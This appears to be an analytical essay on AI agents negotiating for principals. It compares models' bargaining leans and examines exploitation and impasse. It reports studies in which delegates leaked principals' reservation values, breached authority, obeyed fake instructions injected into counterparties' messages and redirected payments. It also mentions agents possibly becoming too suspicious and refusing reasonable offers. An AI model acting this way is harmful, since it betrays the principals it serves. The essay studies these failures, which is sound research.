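Of the three models, Qwen3-Max got the most as the buyer and kept the least as the seller, whichever model was on the other side.

The table also shows that each model shifts the buyer's share by a roughly fixed amount in each role. Gemini-3-Pro's average share as a buyer is 62%, buyers facing Qwen3-Max average 79%, and the whole table averages 61%. If the shifts were exactly fixed, Gemini-3-Pro would get 62 + 79 − 61 = 80% when buying from Qwen3-Max, and it got 79%. The same calculation is accurate to within three points for all nine pairings. This is good evidence that a lean belongs to the model, since it persists across counterparts. It also suggests that each model has two leans, one for buying and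 one for selling.

Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, since it took 67% of the surplus when buying from other companies' models. That average is high in large part because half of those purchases were from Qwen3-Max, the softest seller. Qwen3-Max never bought from the softest seller in a mixed pairing, because that seller was itself. Gemini-3-Pro still leads if buying and selling count equally, with an average of 55% across the table, compared with 49% for GPT-5.2 and 46% for Qwen3-Max.

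A firm that buys as often as it sells would therefore see only a nine-point gap between the best and worst of these models. The gap would be much wider for a firm that only sells, since GPT-5.2 kept 50% of the surplus as a seller and Qwen3-Max kept 21%. Most principals either only buy or only sell in a given market, so a benchmark that averages a model's results over both roles could hide most of what matters to them.

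The models also bargained in recognisable ways. Gemini-3-Pro's opening offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 focused on fair splits and covering costs in its written reasoning. As a seller, Qwen3-Max mostly responded with its cost plus a margin, which left the buyer to set the terms.

### Models from the same family

Two delegates may run on different models from the same company, and those models don't always bargain alike. In self-play, OpenAI's three models were within 4 points of one another and Google's were within 10, but Alibaba's were spread over 39.

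Even OpenAI's models were less alike than self-play suggested. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini gave buyers similar shares in self-play, 38% and 42%. But when Liang and Xu paired them with each other in 480 negotiations, the buyer got 52% if GPT-5.2 was buying and only 35% if GPT-5-mini was. Both models favor the seller to a similar degree, but GPT-5.2 bargains harder in both roles, and as a seller it held out longer before settling. This difference didn't show up in self-play because a hard buyer gains no advantage against an equally hard seller.

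The models that now share the work of OpenAI's Dots agents are newer than the ones in this experiment and may differ less from one another. But if they differ as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini did, two customers with the same subscription could get noticeably different prices, depending on which model negotiated for them.

### When people write the briefs

Liang and Xu could isolate the model's effect because every delegate had the same brief, but real principals write their own. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra instead used one model throughout and let people write the prompts for delegates, which then bargained with each other in an experimental marketplace.

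According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found that deals between AI delegates varied more than deals between people, even though the delegates ran the same model. People differ in what they ask for and how they ask for it, and delegation seems to have magnified those differences.

This is strong evidence that delegates on one model don't all behave identically. It is weaker evidence against a shared lean, because deals can vary widely and still lean the same way on average. Suppose varied prompts raise the standard deviation of the noise in each deal from 20 points to 30. Over 10,000 independent deals, the extra noise would still average out almost entirely, but a soft lean of 12 points would not. Greater variety might even help hide the lean, because each principal's results would seem to depend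 mostly on their own instructions.

An experiment with a single model also cannot show how much a different model would have changed the average, but it can compare the model with people. Qian and colleagues, for example, had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then gave language models the same starting positions. Each player held coloured chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, so players could gain by swapping.

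In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%, but they bargained differently. GPT-4o tended to propose trades that gave a lot to the other players, who were also copies of GPT-4o and usually accepted. People proposed more evenly balanced trades and were refused more often. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how current models bargain. But total gains can fail to show that a model bargains differently from people, particularly if copies of the model trade only with each other.

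The negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests a larger role for the prompt. Liang and Xu, summarising its 182,812 negotiations, describe prompt strategy as a central driver of the results. MIT Sloan reports that warmer agents achieved better outcomes. The 286 participants had entered a contest, so they had good reason to work on their prompts. Someone selling an old keyboard is unlikely to put in the same effort, and a delegate with a one-line brief has to rely on the model for everything the brief leaves out.

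Variety among prompts protects a market only as long as people keep writing different ones. If thousands of principals copy a prompt that won a competition, their delegates may start to bargain alike even if they run on different models. A supplier's system prompt could have the same effect.

Imas, Lee and Misra varied the principals, Vaccaro and colleagues varied the prompts, and Liang and Xu varied the company that supplied the model. Each team found that the factor it varied was important, which is unsurprising because an experiment can detect only the influence of what it varies. Ranking the factors requires an experiment that changes both the models and the instructions in the same market.

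### Changing the model and the instructions together

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is the closest study of how alike delegates on one model bargain. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude, the company's model, about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then bargained for each person on an open trading floor. Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

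This agrees with the results of Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier market among its employees. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices there, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*.

Whether the model or its instructions appear to matter more depends on how widely each was varied in the test. A large gap in ability between two models will outweigh a small change in wording, while more extreme instructions might reverse the ranking. A more capable model may also do better because it finds swaps that suit both sides, not because it bargains harder or softer. Project Swap therefore supports the claim that the model matters more than instructions in one kind of market, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from a model's lean toward hard or soft bargaining.

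Anthropic's experiment also shows how little a delegate may know about its principal. Participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents'. For any two books, the agent and its principal agreed on which was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but found that the markets fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their participants, rather than because they traded badly.

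Missing information could make different principals' delegates more alike, because it leaves more of the decision to the model. An agent that doesn't know what its principal wants has to guess, and copies of one model may guess alike. In Ballestero and colleagues' naming task, copies of one model often gave matching answers even when rewarded for differing.

Another way to isolate the model is to keep the counterpart fixed. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models each ran online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan and buying stock from suppliers. Fixed rules decided every price, concession and refusal on the suppliers' side, and a language model only put those decisions into words. Because the suppliers' bargaining policy was the same for all 18 models, differences in the results come from the agent running the shops.

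Claude Opus 4.7 was the best negotiator but ranked in the middle on profit, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, ending with 1.43 million yuan. A principal who chooses a delegate by overall business results might therefore pick one that bargains poorly and makes up for it elsewhere.

Fan and colleagues also looked at 8,647 repeat purchases, in which an agent bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. Although the agents could keep notes on past deals, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining the price down as the year went on. Most of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and they single out Qwen3.8-Max-Preview as the model that improved most over the year, so an independent replication would be welcome. A human buyer who pays too much might learn from the experience, but if the general result holds, delegates that share a habit of conceding too easily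 may go on conceding on every order. Experience would then do little to make copies of the same model bargain differently.

On December 5, 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, which may be the largest comparison of current models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the analysis examines which model comes out ahead when two agents bargain, and why. Yale's announcement did not name the models or the winner, so it adds no evidence yet on how large the differences are.

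### How much a principal can change

The discount factor, which sets how patient a side is, had the largest effect of any instruction in Liang and Xu's experiment. They compared four influences on the buyer's share: the two sides' patience, the model's tier, the level of demand and which side opened. They did not include the company that made the model. Together, the four explained only 15.4% of the total variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that, or about 14% of the total, so setting the discount factor gives a principal only limited control over the result.

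Patience strongly affects how delegates split the surplus, but changing the model can have a larger effect. Buyers got 40% of the surplus with the discount factors that most favoured the seller and 71% with those that most favoured the buyer, a difference of 31 points. With the same instructions, self-play between two copies of GPT-5.2 and self-play between two copies of Qwen3-Max differed by 54 points.

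The models also responded less to patience than theory predicts. In the equilibrium, the same change in discount factors would have moved the buyer's share from 13% to 91%, or 78 points. With the models, it moved about 40% as far. All nine pulled the extreme cases towards an even split. Such a delegate would tend to get less than the equilibrium share for a principal in a strong bargaining position and more for one in a weak position.

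Even the 31 points overstate what one principal can do, because they come from changing the factors on both sides. Each delegate also knew the other's factor, and a seller who knows that the buyer can wait has a reason to concede sooner. In an ordinary negotiation the seller would not see the buyer's brief, and Liang and Xu did not test whether patience works as well when the other side doesn't know about it.

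One experiment tested what happens when a principal misstates its patience to its own delegate. When the principal's true discount factor was 0.9, giving the delegate that figure produced the best average result for sellers with all nine models, but for buyers with only four. Buyers using the other five models did better when the principal told the delegate to be less patient than the principal was. With a stated factor of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini buyers gained 278 and GPT-5-mini buyers gained 234, on contracts with a surplus of roughly 960 or 2,160. Picking the best of three settings after seeing the results will exaggerate such gains somewhat. Still, an instruction that helps one model can hurt another, so a principal who changes models may have to rewrite its instructions.

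Changing how the delegates bargained had less effect. When Liang and Xu removed the messages and let the delegates exchange only numbers, the buyer's share showed no detectable change for five of the nine models, though it rose from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini. Removing all mention of discounting lengthened negotiations from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, but Qwen models still favoured buyers the most and OpenAI models the least. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason changed the speed of its bargaining but not the split. A model's lean towards buyers or sellers seems to lie mostly in the numbers it offers and accepts, which would explain why telling a delegate to sound tougher can achieve so little.

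This is hard to reconcile with the competition, where warmth helped. The most likely reason is that the competition involved open-ended conversation, in which a friendly agent can keep the other side talking and learn what it wants. In Liang and Xu's contract, the agents had only a quantity and a payment to settle. Style may therefore matter more in negotiations over many loosely defined terms, and the model's numerical tendencies may matter more in haggling over a price.

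This evidence suggests that a model gives its delegates a default way of bargaining, and that instructions shift them away from it by an amount that varies between models. Concrete instructions about what to offer and what is lost by waiting seem to work better than instructions about tone. How much of the default remains across a market will then depend on how many principals give such instructions and whether they know which direction to correct in. For example, a seller using Qwen3-Max would need to know that it bargains softly when selling, and could not learn this from the model's record as a buyer.

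Suppose 10,000 buyers use a model with a soft lean of 12 points, and half of them write instructions that correct it perfectly. The market mean is then off by 6 points instead of 12, and on the item with a surplus of 40, the buyers' total loss falls from 48,000 to 24,000. The 5,000 buyers who didn't correct the lean still lose 4.80 each.

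## Exploitation of a soft lean by a few outliers

The buyers who lose 4.80 each in that example are dealing with ordinary sellers. An outlier seller that has worked out what makes the model concede can take more. It finds a tactic that works on one delegate, then uses that tactic on every other copy it meets.

Copies of one model share their weaknesses, so an outlier who finds a tactic that works on one copy can reuse it on the others, whereas a swindler has to start again with each human victim. If the model is on public sale, the outlier can also rent a copy and practise in private without alerting anyone. The first success may take weeks of trial and error, but repeating it takes almost no effort, and the tactic keeps working until the supplier changes the model or adds a safeguard.

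The delegates may do little to stop this exploitation. Most of the models Fan and colleagues tested got no better at bargaining with a supplier they had bought from before, so a delegate may keep losing to an outlier it meets every month. The isolation that protects each Muse user's data also prevents one agent from warning another. The company that runs the model may be the only party able to see the pattern, and the pattern is harder to see if one deceiver trades under many seller identities.

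### When a search pays

An outlier has to pay for the search before it earns anything. Let C be the cost of finding a tactic, N the number of deals the outlier can make before the tactic stops working, and g the average extra gain when the other side runs the target model. If the outlier meets delegates at random and the model has a share s of them, s × N of its deals will be with copies of that model. This gives:

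profit = s × N × g − C

The search is worth making if the profit is positive, so the entry condition is:

model share × reachable deals × gain per deal > cost of search

Suppose, using invented figures, that the search costs $50,000, the tactic gains $5 per deal and the outlier can reach 100,000 deals. If all of those deals were with copies of one model, the tactic would earn $500,000. The search is therefore profitable only if the model's share of the deals exceeds 10%.

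The harm to principals jumps once the model's share is large enough to make the search profitable. At a 9% share, the search would lose money, so a rational outlier doesn't attempt it. At 11%, the outlier takes $5 in each of 11,000 deals, which costs the principals $55,000 and leaves the outlier a $5,000 profit after paying for the search. A principal who chose the model when it was unusual can become a target because others have since chosen it.

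The threshold depends heavily on the other three numbers:

| Case | Share needed |
|---|---|
| The illustration above | 10% |
| The tactic works half as often, so the average gain is $2.50 | 20% |
| The supplier fixes the weakness after 20,000 deals | 50% |
| The search costs $5,000 | 1% |

Exploitative tactics will likely become easier to find, because AI agents can do much of the trial and error. 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes new strategies that appeared in a negotiation contest run by Vaccaro and colleagues and weakened the other agent's ability to serve its principal. In one case, an agent tried to trick its counterpart into revealing private information.

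A tactic may also work on more than one model. If the tactic in the illustration also worked on 5% of the delegates running other models, the share needed would fall from 10% to a little over 5%. Some overlap seems likely, because models from different companies often make the same errors.

In a very large market, a model's share may hardly matter, because even a small share can include enough copies to make the model worth attacking. Suppose a model has 2% of 10 million deals. That is 200,000 deals, twice as many as this outlier can handle. If the outlier can recognise the model, perhaps from its writing style, it can bargain only with its copies and collect the full $500,000.

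### Why soft copies do each other little harm

When two soft delegates bargain over the item worth 60 to its seller and 100 to its buyer, neither presses for its own end of the range from 68 to 92. Unless the model leans toward buyers or sellers, the average price will be 80, the same as for two equally skilled bargainers. If both delegates reveal their reservation values, they may agree sooner.

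If 2% of sellers are outliers who always hold out for 92, the average price rises only to 80.24, a change that would barely show in market statistics. But each outlier gains 32 from a sale instead of 20, and each buyer who meets one gains 8 instead of 20. A supplier that tested its model only against copies of itself would miss the problem.

Anthropic's book exchange, Project Swap, had some of this mutual softness. 凤凰网科技 reports that some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books ranked lower on their principals' lists so that every agent could get one. Agents instructed to be tough did slightly better for their own principals. The concessions helped other participants and may have been good for the group, but a principal whose agent made one got a less appealing book.

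Even a different model may fail to take advantage of a soft delegate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had delegates negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The informed delegates usually identified these priorities early in their written reasoning. Yet when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one. Sellers tended to use the information to accommodate the buyer and didn't ask for enough in return.

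The main experiments used Qwen3-235B and were repeated with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at profiting from such knowledge. If they are not, the outliers who do serious harm will mostly be people, or agents that people have built for the purpose. These outliers may not need much skill, because the final terms in these negotiations depended far more on the first price either side proposed than on what the two sides valued.

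### Revealing the budget and settling early

Sellers running on ordinary models exploit some soft buyers without special instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other and with copies of themselves over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. They gave both delegates the list price, but gave the wholesale cost only to the seller and the budget only to the buyer. Budgets ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the list price.

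Buyers with a budget above the list price sometimes paid more than that price. In the transcripts, this often began when the seller asked how much the buyer could spend. Buyers had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many gave the figure. The seller then quoted a price close to it, and the buyer accepted. Exploiting a disclosed budget is easier than exploiting a list of preferences, because the seller only has to base the price on one number.

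GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models overpaid in this way. The stronger models (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) did not, but they still bought above their budgets 0.5% to 3% of the time and sold below cost in under 1% of cases, mostly when the buyer's budget was too low for any sensible deal. Qwen2.5-7B bought above its budget 11.8% of the time and sold below cost 7.9% of the time.

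Early settlement was more widespread. Average discounts shrank as budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and the smallest. Some of this may be unavoidable, since a buyer with little money can only afford low prices. But buyers with ample budgets also tended to accept a price as soon as it fell below their limit, despite instructions to get the lowest price they could. A principal who sets a generous limit to avoid losing a purchase could end up overpaying on every order.

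Zhu and colleagues also found deadlocks, in which a buyer's delegate kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit. Qwen2.5-7B did this especially often when its budget was low. Many of these buyers could not have afforded any price that covered the seller's cost, so their deadlocks wasted computing time but did not lose a worthwhile deal.

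Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weaker model costs its principal by comparing model pairings on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers paid an average of 6% less than the list price. Replacing the buyer with one of three weaker models raised the average payment by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller with one lowered it by 7% to 14%.

Sellers probably lost more because the list price was public. A buyer who would otherwise get a 6% discount cannot lose much more than that without paying above the list price, an obvious warning sign. A seller gets no such warning until the price falls to its cost. Where list prices are public, a soft lean may therefore cost a model more when it sells than when it buys.

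The newest models in this experiment came out in the first half of 2025, so its specific failure rates are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform today. They may be more relevant to the small models that run on a phone or laptop. Zhu and colleagues warn about consumers using such models to bargain with merchants who run much larger ones.

### The price of a disclosed limit

Some newer models also give away their principals' limits. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026. The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, covers situations such as refunds, medical bills, deposits and private sales, and holds the models to duties that the law places on human agents. Loyalty requires a delegate to refuse any deal worse than its principal's reservation value. The delegate must also stay within its authority, ask first where it needs permission,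 and keep its principal's confidences.

Across all the models, delegates breached at least one of these duties in 48% of 13,755 agreements. The rate was 18% for Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and 96% for the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B. These figures include delegates that won a good price but did not ask permission, and 29% of the agreements with a breach still left the principal better off than at the reservation value, so the breach rate is not the share of principals that counterparts exploited.

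Most models were better at respecting the reservation value than at keeping it secret. Depending on the model, delegates accepted a deal worse than this value in 1% to 26% of negotiations, but disclosed the value to the other side in 2% to 80%. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model overall, disclosed it least often among the larger models but still did so occasionally. In one billing dispute, it asked for a $165 credit, added that the principal needed at least $145, and got $145.

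Liu measured the effect of such a sentence against a counterparty that follows fixed rules. A careful rule-based delegate obtained 70% of the best available surplus on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the delegate's reservation value and left the rest of its strategy unchanged, the delegate obtained nothing above that value. In a similar test with two language models, the sentence reduced the delegate's gain by about 30% of the best available surplus in negotiations that reached a deal without disclosure.

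These losses are a worst case because the scripted counterparty offers exactly the disclosed limit and stays there. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. This failure protects a soft delegate from careless counterparties, but an outlier could write the same few rules that Liu did.

Liu also varied the counterparty's tactics. False urgency and invented legal limits had no detectable effect on average. Instructions slipped into the counterparty's messages were more effective, and delegates followed them 5% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Ordinary tough bargaining also worsened results. Delegates reached the right outcome without a breach 38% of the time against a cooperative counterparty, 30% against one that made very low offers, and 29% against one that stonewalled.

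Slipped-in instructions succeeded most often against Qwen3.5-9B (57%) and least often against Gemma-4-E2B (5%). If a tactic had these success rates and earned $10 each time it worked, then with the search cost and number of deals from the earlier illustration, attacking Qwen3.5-9B would be profitable once more than about 9% of delegates ran it. An outlier attacking Gemma-4-E2B could at best break even, and only if every delegate in the market ran it. Yet Gemma-4-E2B had a slightly lower overall score than Qwen3.5-9B, so a general ranking of delegates may not show which ones an outlier would target.

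Simple safeguards did not remove the weakness in Qwen3.5-9B, the only model Liu tried them on. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. A program that blocked unauthorised actions stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but it did not check messages, so the delegate kept disclosing its limit.

The tests do not cover the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Liu also turned off extended reasoning where possible, or set it low, which may have made some models perform worse than they would in normal use. The tests therefore provide fairly strong evidence that recent open models can be too soft, but much less evidence about the models behind the most popular consumer agents.

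### Taking the first offer

An outlier can also profit without deceiving anyone. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistants bought meals and building work for customers from agents representing businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. The preference was weakest in contractor hiring by GPT-4.1, which chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

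A customer who takes the first proposal loses nothing if the others are no better, but loses out if a fast business offers a worse deal. Suppose three sellers would accept 70, 80 and 92 for an item worth 100 to the buyer, and the one asking 92 replies first. A buyer's delegate that accepts immediately pays 22 more than it had to. The seller needs only a fast reply to exploit this weakness, and can find it with almost no effort because Bansal and colleagues have already published it.

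Using delegates from several companies would not have helped much, because the models that shared this habit came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. Competition among outliers might help, because if every seller learns to reply instantly, the first offer is no longer especially likely to be a bad one. Buyers would still lose the benefit of comparing prices.

The models differed much more in how they handled deception. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses make false claims about themselves or their rivals, or include fake instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly resisted, although a strongly worded fake instruction sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to several tactics, and fake instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

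Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions. A model can be very hard to fool and still settle too readily, so a supplier that tests only whether its model can be deceived may leave a soft lean in place. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear whether current models still settle too readily.

### Opus and Haiku in one market

Like Project Swap, Anthropic's earlier Project Deal, published in April 2026, involved real people and real goods. The participants were 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. In December 2025, they told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The agents then posted items, haggled and made deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking with the employees.

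Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about this difference, or which market would count, until they had completed a survey. The market that counted was an all-Opus one. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

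| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Price of an item that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equal, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The $2.68 and $2.45 estimates adjust for the model on the other side, while the $3.64 estimate comes from a direct comparison of 44 items. A gap of around $2.50 is more than a tenth of the average price across all the markets, which was $20.05. Some gaps were much wider. For example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a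 Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated disadvantage of buying with Haiku. The rest of the difference may be because Haiku did especially badly against Opus, but the goods in the two sets of deals also differed.

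Participants barely noticed the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, that split is compatible with no preference or with quite a strong one. But if principals don't notice losing $2.50 on a $20 purchase, they won't complain to the supplier, and an outlier taking a similar amount could keep doing so for a long time.

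Asking for aggressive bargaining did not reliably help. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Their items sold for about $6 more, mostly because those sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found an advantage of about $1, which was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which was also not significant.

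Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and decide who had asked for aggressive bargaining, so the instructions were not randomly assigned. The participants were also volunteer colleagues, some of whom wanted to seem nice. Strangers with more at stake might write more forceful briefs or respond to them differently. Even so, the results suggest that telling a weak delegate to be tough may be a poor substitute for using a better model.

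### From a capability gap to a reusable tactic

Project Deal measured a gap in capability between two models. The Opus agents got better prices through ordinary bargaining, not by looking for a flaw in Haiku, and Anthropic deliberately kept the market from being especially adversarial. An outlier exploiting a monoculture, by contrast, might have a weaker model, or none, and profit solely from knowing one trick that works on every copy.

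The difference affects how the harm grows. A principal who rents a stronger model gets its advantage without any search, so there is no effort to recoup or threshold to pass. Other principals also have a reason to upgrade, which narrows the gap. By contrast, a reusable tactic becomes more rewarding as more people choose the model it exploits, even if that model is the best one available.

No published study appears to have measured how much an attacker earns from one tactic across a real market as one model's share of the delegates rises. The agents in Bansal and colleagues' study did not learn from earlier deals, so no business could discover a tactic and reuse it. Liu measured how often tactics work on each model but did not simulate a market. Project Deal compared markets with and without Haiku, but never made Haiku the dominant model. A direct test would give an attacker a fixed search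 budget, let it reuse whatever it found, and repeat the market with the target model at, say, 5%, 20% and 80% of the delegates.

Each real case so far involves a single agent. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and everything else in its inventory. Nobody has tested whether the same approach would work on a thousand shops that use that agent.

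Suppliers have a reason to make their models warier, but they could go too far. According to 凤凰网科技, a person familiar with Anthropic's work told the Financial Times that the company is considering how suspicious its agents should be of AI counterparts, and wants to avoid making them paranoid. A change to the model can protect every copy at once, but if it makes the model too suspicious, every copy may start refusing reasonable offers.

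## Impasse when both sides run a hard-leaning model

A supplier that makes its model warier as a buyer will probably make it warier as a seller too, and eventually a buyer's delegate and a seller's delegate running that model will negotiate with each other. If each insists on 80% of the surplus, an item worth 60 to its seller and 100 to its buyer will go unsold, because the seller's delegate will accept no less than 92 and the buyer's will offer no more than 68.

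The 80% makes this look like a problem of extreme greed, but a much milder lean is enough. If both delegates insist on a share d of a surplus S, the seller's lowest price exceeds the buyer's highest by:

gap = (2 × d − 1) × S

With d at 80%, the gap is 24. With d at 51%, it is only 0.80, but the two sides still reach no deal. A delegate that demands 51% would seem quite reasonable to anyone who watched it bargain with softer counterparts, yet it would never reach a deal with a copy of itself. Unlike a soft lean, this fault is easy to find before release, because a supplier only has to let two copies bargain.

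### The demand game

The mathematician John Nash studied a simple version of this problem in 1953. In the Nash demand game, two players each name the share of a prize they want, at the same moment and without consulting each other. Both get what they named if the shares add up to 100% or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

A pair of demands is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own demand. Every pair that adds up to exactly 100% is an equilibrium, including 50 and 50, 80 and 20, and 99 and 1. Two demands of 80% are not, since either player could get 20% instead of nothing by demanding 20%. The theory therefore implies that two hard delegates are making a mistake, but not which of them should give way.

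Haggling over the item has a similar structure. If two soft delegates settle at 80 on average, the gains are:

| | Soft seller | Hard seller |
|---|---|---|
| Soft buyer | 20 each | Buyer 8, seller 32 |
| Hard buyer | Buyer 32, seller 8 | Nothing for either |

A delegate does better by being hard against a soft counterpart and soft against a hard one. Suppose delegates from many unrelated suppliers meet, and each is hard 60% of the time. A hard delegate gains 32 in the 40% of meetings where the other side is soft, or 12.80 on average. A soft delegate gains 8 in 60% of meetings and 20 in the rest, which also averages 12.80, so no delegate would benefit from changing. Both sides are hard in 36% of meetings (0.6 × 0.6), and these end in impasse.

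Now suppose both sides run the same model, which bargains hard 60% of the time, and all its copies do so at the same time. Impasse then occurs in 60% of meetings, and the average gain falls to 8. The delegates bargain no harder than before, but a hard delegate now always meets another hard delegate.

### Refusing to give way on purpose

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling explained why a bargainer might choose to be inflexible. A buyer who cannot go above a certain price, and can prove it, leaves the seller to choose between that price and no sale. Schelling imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain amount. Sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change has a similar effect. The danger is that both sides commit at once to incompatible terms.

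Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models this danger formally. Two bargainers decide simultaneously whether to try to commit to a demand. Each then learns privately how much it would lose by backing down. If one would lose little, it accepts the other's terms, but if both would lose too much, there is no deal. Crawford showed that rational bargainers may both take this risk because each gains if the other backs down, so an impasse doesn't prove that either bargained foolishly.

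Crawford's bargainers each learn separately how hard it would be to back down, which makes an impasse less likely. If both have committed and each has a 30% chance of being unable to back down, both are stuck only 9% of the time. If a habit of their shared model keeps them from backing down, both may be stuck nearly 30% of the time.

A principal can also commit a delegate without meaning to. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) tested a method in which a fixed schedule sets the buyer's offers, raising them steadily from half the budget to all of it. Six models used it to buy from a seller running DeepSeek-V3.2. When a single product was for sale, they made a deal 36.2% of the time, compared with 96.4% when a standard prompt let them reason before each move. The rate with the schedule ranged from 4.9% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.7% for Gemini-3-Flash.

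The schedule would eventually have offered the buyer's entire budget, but it failed because its offers didn't adjust to the seller's behavior. Oh and colleagues found that impatient sellers left before the offers had risen far enough, while patient ones kept talking until the negotiation ended in impasse. Popular negotiating software with such a schedule could cause many negotiations to fail at the same time, even if its customers used different models.

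### When looking elsewhere stops helping

A buyer who meets an unreasonable seller can normally try another, but this helps much less if the sellers' delegates all run the same hard-leaning model. If three delegates each refuse 20% of the time, all three refuse in 0.8% of cases when their refusals are independent, but in 20% when they always refuse together.

Most markets would fall in between, but even partial sharing causes most of the harm that full sharing would. Suppose a shared lean makes every delegate refuse in 10% of cases, and in the other 90% each delegate refuses independently with probability 0.111. Each delegate still refuses 20% of the time, and about half of its refusals come from the lean.

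| Refusals so far | Chance that the next delegate refuses, if independent | Chance with the partly shared lean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 20% | 56% |
| Two | 20% | 91% |

With the partly shared lean, three refusals in a row occur 10.1% of the time. Trying more sellers barely helps, since ten refusals in a row still occur 10% of the time. If refusals were independent, that would happen about one time in ten million. Each refusal makes the shared lean a more likely cause, so trying another seller becomes less worthwhile.

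A person who has failed to buy at 68 from three hard-leaning sellers might raise the offer to 92, which all three would accept. A hard lean on one side of a market may therefore lead to high prices rather than failed negotiations, if the other side can adapt. A buyer's delegate with the same hard lean would keep offering 68.

### Can copies choose differently?

Two hard delegates could agree if one of them yielded while the other held firm. The most direct evidence on whether copies can divide roles like this is a naming task run by Ballestero and colleagues. They asked 301 people and 16 models 12 questions, such as naming a colour or a disease. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of three conditions. The agreement rate is the probability that two independent answers match.

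| Condition | People | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

On average, copies responded to the rewards, but they were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Results varied widely between models. When differing was rewarded, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma3-27B matched 93% of the time, almost exactly as often as with no reward.

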